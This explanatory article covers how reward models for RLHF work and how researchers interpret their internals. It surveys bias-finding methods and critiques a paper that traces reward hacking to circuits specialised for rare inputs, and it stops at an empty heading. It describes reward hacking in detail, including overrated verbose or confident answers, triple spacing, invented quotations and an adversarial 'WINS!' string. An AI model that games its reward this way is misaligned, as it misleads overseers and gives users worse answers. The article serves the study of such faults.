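# Interpreting reward models from the inside: the features behind errors on rare inputs and reward hacking

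## What is a reward model, and what can be seen inside it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would like more. Developers use it to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores replace human ratings because a training run produces too many answers for people to rate.

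A reward model may overrate long answers, confident answers, or kinds of text that were rare in its training data, and a language model optimised against it tends to produce more of whatever it overrates. Most research on these faults tests reward models from the outside. Researchers collect pairs of answers and report how often the reward model gives the higher score to the one that people preferred. In a smaller and newer line of work, researchers look inside the network for the quantities behind a wrong score, hoping to correct them. In *reward-lens*, a paper that presents a software library for such work, Nadaf (2026) calls outside testing of reward models mature and the study of their internals almost non-existent.

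### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect human comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model, now called the policy, answer prompts, and they update it by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. The datasets can be modest in size. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this pattern, Lambert gives roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

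The second step uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent, and the reward model overfit when OpenAI's researchers shuffled them into the data one by one. They instead kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged over them.

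A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects pairs to scores. It makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the chosen answer's score, r_c, is 2 points higher than the rejected answer's score, r_r, the predicted preference for the chosen answer is σ(2), or 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r_c − r_r) over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

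Because the loss is an average, kinds of prompts or answers that appear in very few pairs hardly affect it, so a reward model can be badly wrong about these long-tail inputs and still have a low training loss. The loss also leaves the scores themselves partly undetermined. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point to a more worrying consequence of this ambiguity in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Many different reward functions explain the same preferences, however large the dataset, and it can be impossible to tell a property that makes answers good from one that merely accompanies good answers.

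### The network and its last layer

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Both are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A language model ends in a large matrix that turns its last internal state into one number for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a much smaller layer that outputs a single number, then train the whole model on preference pairs.

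The public reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, for example, represents each token of the prompt and answer as a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes these vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at one token can depend on earlier tokens. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the initial token vector plus all the updates so far.

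The network processes text from left to right, and only the position of the last token has access to the whole prompt and answer. The score comes from there. If h is the final state of the residual stream at that position, the reward is

r = w·h + b

where w is a fixed vector of 4,096 weights and b a constant. The product w·h measures how far h extends along w, and for this reason w has the name reward direction. A change to h at right angles to w leaves the score exactly as it was. That holds at the last step only. In an earlier layer, a change at right angles to w can still alter what later sublayers compute, and so reach the score by a detour.

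Since h is a sum, the score is a sum too. In a 32-layer model it splits into 65 amounts, one for the initial token vector and one for each of the 64 sublayers, plus the constant b. Transformers also rescale their vectors between steps (layer normalisation), which complicates this split. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that researchers usually leave the rescaling out of the equations because, for any one input, it amounts to a fixed factor that only reweights the contributions. However, the factor differs between inputs, and removing a sublayer need not lower the score by the amount that sublayer adds.

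### Features, circuits and the missing vocabulary

The 4,096 numbers are unlabeled, and interpreting them one at a time mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. In practice, this structure is usually a direction. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present in a text by how far the internal state extends along that direction. They can then push the state along the direction to test whether the feature affects the output. The network may also represent the same concept elsewhere in another form, so deleting one direction may not remove the concept.

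A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (parallel units within an attention sublayer) together continue patterns from earlier in the text. A hypothetical circuit in a reward model could consist of a head that detects bullet points and an MLP sublayer that raises the score in response.

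If a reward model gave answers extra score for bullet points, bullet points would be a spurious feature, meaning a property that affects the score but does not itself make the answer better. Lamparth and colleagues define this formally. They fix a list of measurable properties of answers, such as length, sycophancy and confidence, and a distribution of prompts and answers to test on. A property is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other listed properties are known, knowing it does not change the expected true quality of the answer. Whether a property counts as spurious therefore depends on the list and the test distribution. This makes length an awkward case. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and if the list has no separate entry for that content, the definition will count length as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues also use "feature" for something measurable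 in the text, whereas interpretability researchers use it for the direction in the activations that represents that property. A repair to the network acts on the direction, so it works only to the extent that the direction matches the property.

Most tools for looking inside transformers were designed for text generators, and their last step uses the vocabulary matrix. The logit lens, for example, applies this matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to show which next word the network would favour at that depth. A reward model has no vocabulary matrix, so Nadaf uses w instead. Projecting the residual stream at each layer onto w gives a provisional score that one can follow through the layers. The same substitution adapts activation patching (swapping a component's activation for one from another input) and sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal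 state as a few features from a large dictionary).

Reward models are in some respects easier to interpret than language models. Researchers have one output number to explain instead of about 50,000, they know the direction of interest, w, in advance, and preference pairs give them ready-made contrasts between a better and a worse answer. But projecting onto w shows only how much the reward goes up or down, without the readable words that the logit lens provides, so researchers still have to find out what is being rewarded or penalized.

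### How the score changes the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. When N is 1, the scores have no effect. As N grows, selection can pick answers that the policy generates more rarely.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers and the reward model scores them, while another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more likely if the outcome beats the estimate and less likely if it falls short. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the policy wrote the answer, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. This keeps one batch of answers from changing the policy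 too much.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek, saves memory by doing without a value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the answer. The division matters when the score is learned, because a group whose scores differ only in the second decimal place produces updates as strong as one whose scores lie several points apart.

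Without a constraint, any such algorithm would increase the score regardless of how far the policy moved from where it started. Developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, in most cases a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over answers that the policy writes. The objective becomes the expected score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes the same distance more heavily.

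This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states for a reward model of the Bradley-Terry kind:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the reference policy and R the reward model's score. Lambert derives the formula by first dividing the objective by −β, which turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − R/β. The next step is to multiply the reference policy by exp(R/β) and rescale it so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then equals the divergence between π and this reweighted reference, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is the reweighted reference.

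If the reference policy writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 2 points, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes the higher-scoring answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 55, and at β = 0.1 it is about 485 million. Doubling all scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Therefore, as Lamparth and colleagues stress, two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, would be the same for both.

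The formula also shows how well the penalty protects against errors on rare answers. Suppose the reference policy writes some strange answer once in a million times and all its other answers have roughly the same score. At β = 1, the strange answer has to score about 14 points above the rest before the optimal policy writes it half the time. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 is enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as keeping the policy close to the training distribution, which is fair when β is large. In practice, β is often small. Lamparth and colleagues use 0.02 in a training experiment of their own, where stopping after 600 steps presumably restrains the policy at least as much as the penalty does.

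### Reward hacking and ordinary error

Reward hacking means getting a higher score from the reward model with an answer that is no better, or is worse. Every reward model makes mistakes, and most of them are not reward hacking. In Nadaf's tests, the Skywork model ordered 93.5% of a small curated set of pairs correctly and got the other 6.5% wrong. Such errors lead to reward hacking only if the policy can produce the kind of answer that is overrated and training pushes it to do so. The policy can't exploit an error that underrates a good answer, though such an error still does harm by depriving the policy of a useful training signal.

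Scoring errors and reward hacking also appear on different data. Researchers measure scoring errors on the audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers. Reward hacking happens on the policy-induced distribution, which consists of the prompts and the optimised policy's answers to them. These answers may look quite unlike those in the audit. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting on similar grounds. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward scores higher even on new prompts, but the score only approximates what people want. His examples are verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

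Showing that reward hacking has occurred requires some measure of true quality, and human ratings throughout a training run are expensive. One common substitute, described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comes from Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The policy trains against another reward model, and the researchers check whether the gold score rises along with that model's score. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had tried something similar in 2022. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. Both designs can miss reward hacking if the two reward models share a bias, such as a preference for length, because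 both will then give the hack a high score.

### Kinds of reward model, and where they are still in use

Skywork's model has a scalar head, which r = w·h + b describes completely. Other designs fit the equation less well. ArmoRM, a public model of the same size, has a multi-objective head, which scores 19 objectives separately and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. It therefore has no single reward direction. Nadaf's library uses the mean of the 19 directions as an approximation and also lets users examine each one.

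Process reward models score reasoning step by step. Annotators label each step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict these labels at the end of each step. To get one score for the whole solution, the user must choose how to combine the step scores, for example by taking the mean or the lowest score. A related type, the outcome reward model, estimates at each token the probability that the final answer will be correct.

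A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model instructed to compare or grade answers in words. It keeps its vocabulary matrix, and the older interpretability tools apply to it with little change, but it has no w to project onto. Judges are much cheaper than human labellers. According to Lambert, they still tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward modelling, and they have biases, such as a preference for their own answers.

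Since 2024, developers have relied less on learned reward models for tasks where a program can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, they now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct or its code passes the tests. Tülu 3, a 2024 open model with a fully published recipe, was trained on about a million preference pairs for general behaviour, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, from 2025, focused mostly on verifiable problems. Its last stage combined more of these problems with preference reward models to improve general behaviour. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models went through RLHF with a mixture of human preferences and feedback from language models. These examples suggest that developers use learned reward models for tone, helpfulness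 and other qualities that no test can settle. It is uncertain how far this pattern holds for the strongest closed models, because the companies behind them have not published full recipes.

Rubrics have begun to replace reward models for some of the remaining tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually written by a language model, that a judge uses to grade each answer. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the ten criteria range from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to engaging language. Developers have used rubrics to train models for scientific reasoning, factuality and long research reports. The grade is still a proxy produced by a network, and Lamparth and colleagues' analysis of reward hacking covers rubric scores and verifiable rewards as well as Bradley-Terry models. Lambert also reports that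 KL penalties, which discourage a model from drifting far from its starting point, have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many developers of reasoning models switch them off.

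## How are the inputs that a reward model misjudges found?

A reward model's average accuracy can hide its errors on rare inputs. Suppose it orders 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 40% of pairs of some rare kind, which make up 2% of a benchmark. Its average accuracy is then 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%. It does worse than chance on the rare pairs, but raising its accuracy on them to 95% would raise the average by only 1.1 points. That is about the size of the margin of error on the average with 1,865 test prompts, the number in one current benchmark. Measuring accuracy separately on the rare pairs would reveal the problem, but only if someone already knew which pairs to separate.

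Researchers have to find an error before they can trace it through the network. Some methods find unusual prompts, others find unusual answers, and others find biases that affect ordinary text.

### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The prompts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and some pairs are deliberately hard, such as a correct program next to a buggy one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

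The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished queries from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. The six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("focus"), precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and ties. The ties domain uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

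Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The leader in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on precise instructions. Each domain has equal weight in the average, so the 160 instruction prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts. This keeps larger domains from outweighing small ones, but a rare kind of prompt without its own domain still has little effect on the average. Malik and colleagues found that the benchmark predicts best-of-N results well but is a weaker guide to reinforcement learning, where results can drop sharply if the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

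### Asking a language model for candidate biases

Researchers who suspect a particular bias can test for it directly, as *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does for length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses a language model to suggest possible biases.

They begin with an attribute, a short description that a text either fits or doesn't, such as ending with "Hope this helps!" A language model rewrites an answer so that one version has the attribute and the other lacks it, with as few other changes as possible. The strength of the bias is the average difference in score between the two versions:

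R(A) = average of [R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)]

Claude Sonnet 4.5 stands in for human judges and compares the same versions. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is positive but Claude picks the version with the attribute less than half the time.

The search covers 20 handwritten topics. For each topic, a language model writes user prompts, several open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues don't tell this model that they are looking for biases, because it might then list biases described in its training data. They group similar proposals, measure each one, keep those with high reward but low approval from the judge, and ask for variations on these. After several rounds, the remaining candidates have to pass statistical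 tests on new prompts, with rewrites from three companies' models, and then a manual check.

Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on a final test set. The oddest finding was that answers to questions about political opinions scored higher with three spaces between words. The idea came from a single typo in the sampled answers. The first proposal, spelling errors, lowered the score by 0.40 points, and the second, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the score by 0.91, and triple spacing raised it by 0.41, although the judge almost never preferred the triple-spaced version.

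A more worrying case involved questions about events that never happened. The search produced a candidate bias towards answers with an invented quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific but subtly false details about the event. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while the judge favoured them in only about 16% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that the answer with the false details is preferred.

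The method can thus find rare answers, such as triple-spaced text, and biases on unusual prompts if someone has listed the topic. It also works on common inputs. In a preliminary check, bold text raised the score on a broad mixture of 512 prompts, but lists raised it only on how-to questions, so a search over the broad mixture alone would have missed the preference for lists.

To estimate what the proposal step overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any answer with a chosen attribute (an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or bulleted lists), subtracted the same amount in the scores that stood in for the judge's, and added random noise to both. The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, but it did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the attribute.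 The exact rates are uncertain because each setting had only ten trials. In the first round, the language model can only propose properties that occur in the samples, but later rounds can go further, as they did when they moved from typos to spacing. With equal numbers of proposals, five rounds of refinement did better than one large round, though Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

This kind of search has more trouble with rare prompts because R(A) is an average over a topic. An attribute that adds 5 points on 2% of the prompts and nothing on the rest has a strength of only 0.1. The search will also miss faults outside its topics, faults that no short description captures, and any bias that the judge shares.

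*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from mistakes instead. It samples 50 preference pairs for each reward model and generates possible explanations for the scores. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference and editing the answers in both directions confirms the effect. However, 50 pairs is a small sample. For the imaginary reward model with 93.9% accuracy, it would contain on average between two and three errors on ordinary pairs, and more than half of such samples would contain no error of the rare kind.

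### Scoring every one-token answer

If answers are short enough, researchers can test all of them without a hypothesis about which ones matter. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including code fragments, emoji and pieces of words that a policy would hardly ever write.

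Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The smaller one, built on Gemma, gave its top scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs, words for violent crime, and some names for groups of people. The other ranked "freedom" first and put mostly code fragments at the bottom, but "homosexuals" was second from last in its entire vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that names for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of the training data. They could not check this because developers document that data poorly.

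They also compared the scores with rankings from a website where volunteers choose between two things, people or concepts at a time. "Black people" ranked about 200th of some 7,500 items in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the average ranking of the reward models. The volunteers are not a representative sample, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

Rare words may be at a disadvantage in general. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, more common English words scored higher in all ten reward models. Much of this effect arose because positive words are more common. Once Christian and colleagues controlled for emotional tone, the effect was statistically significant in only two of the ten models, but it was significant in eight when the prompt asked for the *worst* thing ever. They think reward models may inherit this tendency from the language models they are built on. *Reward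 Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) investigates inheritance further, with the same token search and with reward models trained for the purpose.

Most of these errors underrate an answer. Christian and colleagues also looked for longer answers that are overrated, which a policy might exploit. Their method starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient of the score to choose the swaps. For "What is the worst thing ever?", one of the two highest-scoring results was an ungrammatical string that ended with "This famous response WINS!" This search isn't exhaustive, because scoring even every two-token answer with a Llama vocabulary would take about 16 billion evaluations. Both versions of the search find rare answers, but only for the prompts that the researchers choose.

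### Looking for biases in the preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that it is unclear how far results from one-word answers extend to realistic prompts. To find where biases come from, they examine the human choices that reward models learn from.

The researchers first use an OpenAI embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then subtract one answer's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder represents this difference with an average of 4 out of 32 features. The autoencoder works on these embeddings, not on the internal states of a reward model. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the two answers, and the researchers discard descriptions that do not match the feature on other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes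 an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

Applying the method to seven datasets showed that annotators' preferences often conflict. In data from LMArena, a site where the public votes between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, even though many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

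Movva and colleagues then trained a reward model on the LMArena votes. It chose the right answer on 8.9% of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other domains. Only the labels had changed, so the votes caused much of the failure.

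The method is best at finding biases on common inputs. Each feature in Movva and colleagues' main summary occurs in 4% to 45% of a dataset's pairs, and a dictionary of 32 features has little room for rare ones. Sometimes a common bias suggests where to look for a rare failure. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model trained on these pairs might also penalise sustainability on the few prompts that ask about it, but they did not test this.

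The method also cannot find errors that a reward model makes despite its labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features predicted human choices with a score of 0.672, while a fine-tuned reward model scored 0.766. The reward model was evidently using information that the features leave out.

### Preferences that do not carry over to new pairs

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (July 2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compare how reward models treat the same pair with and without having trained on it. They trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 runs and left out of 5. They define counterfactual memorisation as the average predicted probability of the human choice when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it was not. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the difference of 0.6 indicates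 that the reward model handles the pair correctly only because it has trained on it.

They applied this to Community Alignment and to PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, and described each answer by 84 properties to see which ones correlated with memorisation. In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote the answer was among the strongest predictors. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models. When a person had chosen an answer from a generally less popular model, the reward models' predictions were moderately worse if the pair was in the training data and much worse if it was not. Fein and colleagues also found biases toward particular models' styles in five strong reward models, so the effect is probably not limited to PRISM.

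In Community Alignment, where all answers come from one model, user characteristics mattered more. Predictions were much worse for unseen users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the data was collected. But that round was meant to recruit less educated people, so it is hard to separate the effect of recruitment from a real difference in preferences.

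Length and compliance showed a clearer pattern. Reward models that had not trained on a pair tended to favour the longer or more complex answer and the one that complied with the request, so they had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs with the most memorisation typically had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word. Memorisation was strongest for pairs in which the user had a large and obvious preference, where further training lowers the loss but does little to improve predictions on new pairs.

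These reward models predicted most unseen pairs correctly, and pairs with high memorisation were rare. This makes the method well suited to finding long-tail inputs, in particular unusual preferred answers, without guessing beforehand what they will look like. It requires the original training data and many training runs, so Verhoeven and colleagues limited the computation by using a language model with only 1 billion parameters. A smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. Five held-out runs per pair still leave considerable noise, and the properties explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. The results are also correlational, and Verhoeven and colleagues write that establishing causes would require controlled edits to the reward model's internal representations.

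## Are errors on rare inputs the cause of reward hacking?

Reward models see few unusual inputs in training, and strong optimisation can lead a policy to write unusual answers, so policies may be exploiting the reward model's errors on rare inputs. Liu (2025) takes this idea furthest in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, arguing that reward hacking is fundamentally a failure to generalise to rare inputs and that particular circuits inside the reward model are responsible.

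According to Liu, reward models develop separate circuits for rare kinds of preference. Liu also argues that these circuits get little training, so their outputs are overconfident and inconsistent, and policies learn to move towards the inputs where the scores are unreliable. The premise about training data is plausible, because *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the datasets behind reward models as small and heavily biased towards common cases. The rest is hypothesis, since Liu calls the work a position paper and reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of it by October 2026.

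### Circuits for rare cases

Liu treats the inputs to a reward model as a mixture of common ("head") and rare ("tail") cases:

p(x) = α·p_head(x) + (1 − α)·p_tail(x)

Here α is the share of common cases. The score is a weighted sum of circuit activations plus a remainder:

R(x) = w₁a₁(x) + … + w_k a_k(x) + ε(x)

A circuit is specialised for the tail if its activation is on average stronger on rare inputs than on common ones, by more than some threshold τ:

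E_tail[|a_i(x)|] − E_head[|a_i(x)|] > τ

For example, a circuit with an average strength of 0.9 on rare inputs and 0.2 on common ones counts as specialised for any τ below 0.7. This definition concerns how strongly a circuit responds, not whether it responds correctly. If the rare inputs were in French, a circuit that recognised French would qualify even if the reward model judged French answers perfectly.

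Liu also gives an upper bound on the error on rare inputs:

L_tail ≤ L_head + C·√(n·log(1/δ)/N) + b·Div

In this bound, n is the number of tail-specialised circuits, N is the number of rare training examples, and Div is the "divergence" between the circuits for rare and common cases. The middle term has a familiar form, halving when the number of rare examples quadruples. But Liu doesn't prove the bound or define the divergence, so nobody can calculate the right-hand side or check the inequality. Liu concludes from the bound that errors on rare inputs increase with the number of specialised circuits. That would not follow even if the bound were proven, because an upper limit on the error can rise without the error rising.

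### Finding the circuits and repairing them

The proposed training method, Circuit-Aware Reward Training (CART), begins by searching for tail-specialised circuits. Researchers first compute each neuron's average activation on rare inputs minus its average on common inputs, and keep the neurons with large differences. They then group neurons that have higher mutual information, a measure of how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's, on rare inputs than on common ones. Finally, they use activation patching to check that changing a group's activations changes the score.

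The first step would produce many false candidates. A reward model with the architecture of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Liu doesn't specify how large a difference has to be. If researchers accepted every neuron whose difference was significant at p < 0.001, about 459 would be expected to pass by chance even if no neuron treated rare inputs differently. A threshold corrected for the number of tests, around p < 10⁻⁷, would remove nearly all of them.

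Real but irrelevant differences are harder to remove. Rare texts differ from common ones in topic, length and vocabulary, and many neurons respond to these differences. Patching can confirm that a group of neurons affects the score, but not that the effect is a mistake. Comparing rare pairs that the reward model orders correctly with rare pairs that it gets wrong would be more informative. The search also averages activations with their signs, while the definition uses their absolute size. A neuron that is strongly positive on half of the rare inputs and strongly negative on the other half could therefore fit the definition and still have an average difference of zero.

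Once researchers have found the circuits, they rank them by a vulnerability score with three components:

Vuln(c) = a₁·(1 − Consist(c)) + a₂·Sens(c) + a₃·(1 − Cov(c))

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are adjustable. Consistency, Consist(c), is 1 minus a fraction. The fraction is the circuit's average deviation from its mean activation over similar rare inputs, divided by its largest activation. A circuit with activations 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a consistency of 1, and one with activations 0, 2, 0 and 2 has a consistency of 0.5. Sensitivity, Sens(c), is the largest change in reward that a small disturbance of the circuit can cause, averaged over rare inputs. Coverage, Cov(c), is the share of rare inputs on which the circuit is clearly active.

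Liu's explanation of consistency contradicts the formula. The text describes *high* consistency as a sign of exploitable uncertainty, but the formula scores a circuit as more vulnerable when consistency is *low*. This may be a slip. Either way, no part of the score compares the reward with what people prefer. A circuit that reliably gave extra reward to invented quotations would be perfectly consistent, so it would get a lower vulnerability score even though its reliability would make it easier for a policy to exploit. Low coverage also raises the score, so a circuit that correctly handles one narrow kind of question is marked as more vulnerable because it is active on few rare inputs.

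Liu proposes four interventions for the circuits with the highest scores:

- **Data augmentation.** Researchers generate new examples that activate the vulnerable circuits as strongly as possible, and train the reward model to give each one a target reward.
- **Circuit regularisation.** They add a penalty for variance in the activations of these circuits across rare inputs.
- **Progressive strengthening.** They give rare examples little weight at the start of training and gradually raise it to full weight.
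- **Ensembling.** They average several reward models with complementary circuits, choosing the weights that minimise the error on rare examples.

Augmentation needs correct rewards for synthetic rare cases, and Liu does not explain where these would come from. The existing reward model can't supply them, since its scores on rare cases may be wrong. Human annotators could, but they usually compare answers rather than assign absolute scores. They may also disagree about texts built to maximise a circuit's activation, because such texts can be very strange. Ensembling and progressive strengthening also need target rewards, but for real examples.

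The variance penalty could increase errors on rare inputs. Taken alone, it is smallest when the circuit has the same activation on every rare input. A constant activation adds the same amount to the scores of both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the comparison and the circuit no longer helps to tell good rare answers from bad ones. The other training terms would work against this, but Liu gives no reason to expect a good balance. Liu acknowledges that interpretability methods require a lot of resources, that circuits may overlap, and that evaluation on rare cases would require new benchmarks.

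### Neurons for rare words in language models

The hypothesis of specialised circuits comes from research on how language models predict rare words. In *Emergent Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li studied neurons in the last MLP sublayer of small open models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's next-token loss changed on rare words from a 25,088-token sample of web text. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% of the neurons had an unusually strong influence on the loss for rare words. In *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), Liu compared rare and common tokens and found a similar group of 15 to 20 highly influential neurons only for the rare tokens.

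Both papers define "rare" broadly, as roughly the less frequent half of tokens. A follow-up by Liu, Wang and Li, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), uses the bottom 15% after removing the very rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently across analyses. The evidence is therefore weakest for the rarest tokens, which matter most to an account of the long tail.

It is also unclear whether these results apply to reward models. The neurons in these experiments help a language model *predict* a rare word, and they lie just before the vocabulary matrix, which reward models lack. A reward model inherits neurons from the language model it was built on, but training on preferences may change what they do. A rare preference case also doesn't have to contain rare words. For example, a question about an event that never happened can consist entirely of common words.

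Even within language models, the evidence for distinct circuits is mixed. *Emergent Specialization* describes the influential neurons as a coordinated group, but its appendix reports an average correlation between their activations of at most 0.052. In two of the five models, this was about the same as, or lower than, the correlation between random neurons. Liu's later paper found that the influential neurons formed no more distinct clusters than random ones, and that no attention heads were reserved for them. Removing the most important head reduced the neurons' activation by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head. Liu describes these findings as correlational. They fit poorly with CART's search for coherent groups of neurons, although a loosely coordinated set could exist without forming clusters.

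The closest evidence from reward models is indirect. Nadaf split the score into contributions from the 64 sublayers and listed the ten largest contributors for each of four types of preference pair, which tested helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In the Skywork model, any two lists shared nine or ten sublayers. In ArmoRM, which scores several objectives separately, they shared six to eight. The Skywork result suggests that sublayers specialise little by type of preference. But each MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons, which might specialise without affecting the lists. Nadaf also did not compare rare inputs with common ones.

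### How a rare answer can become common

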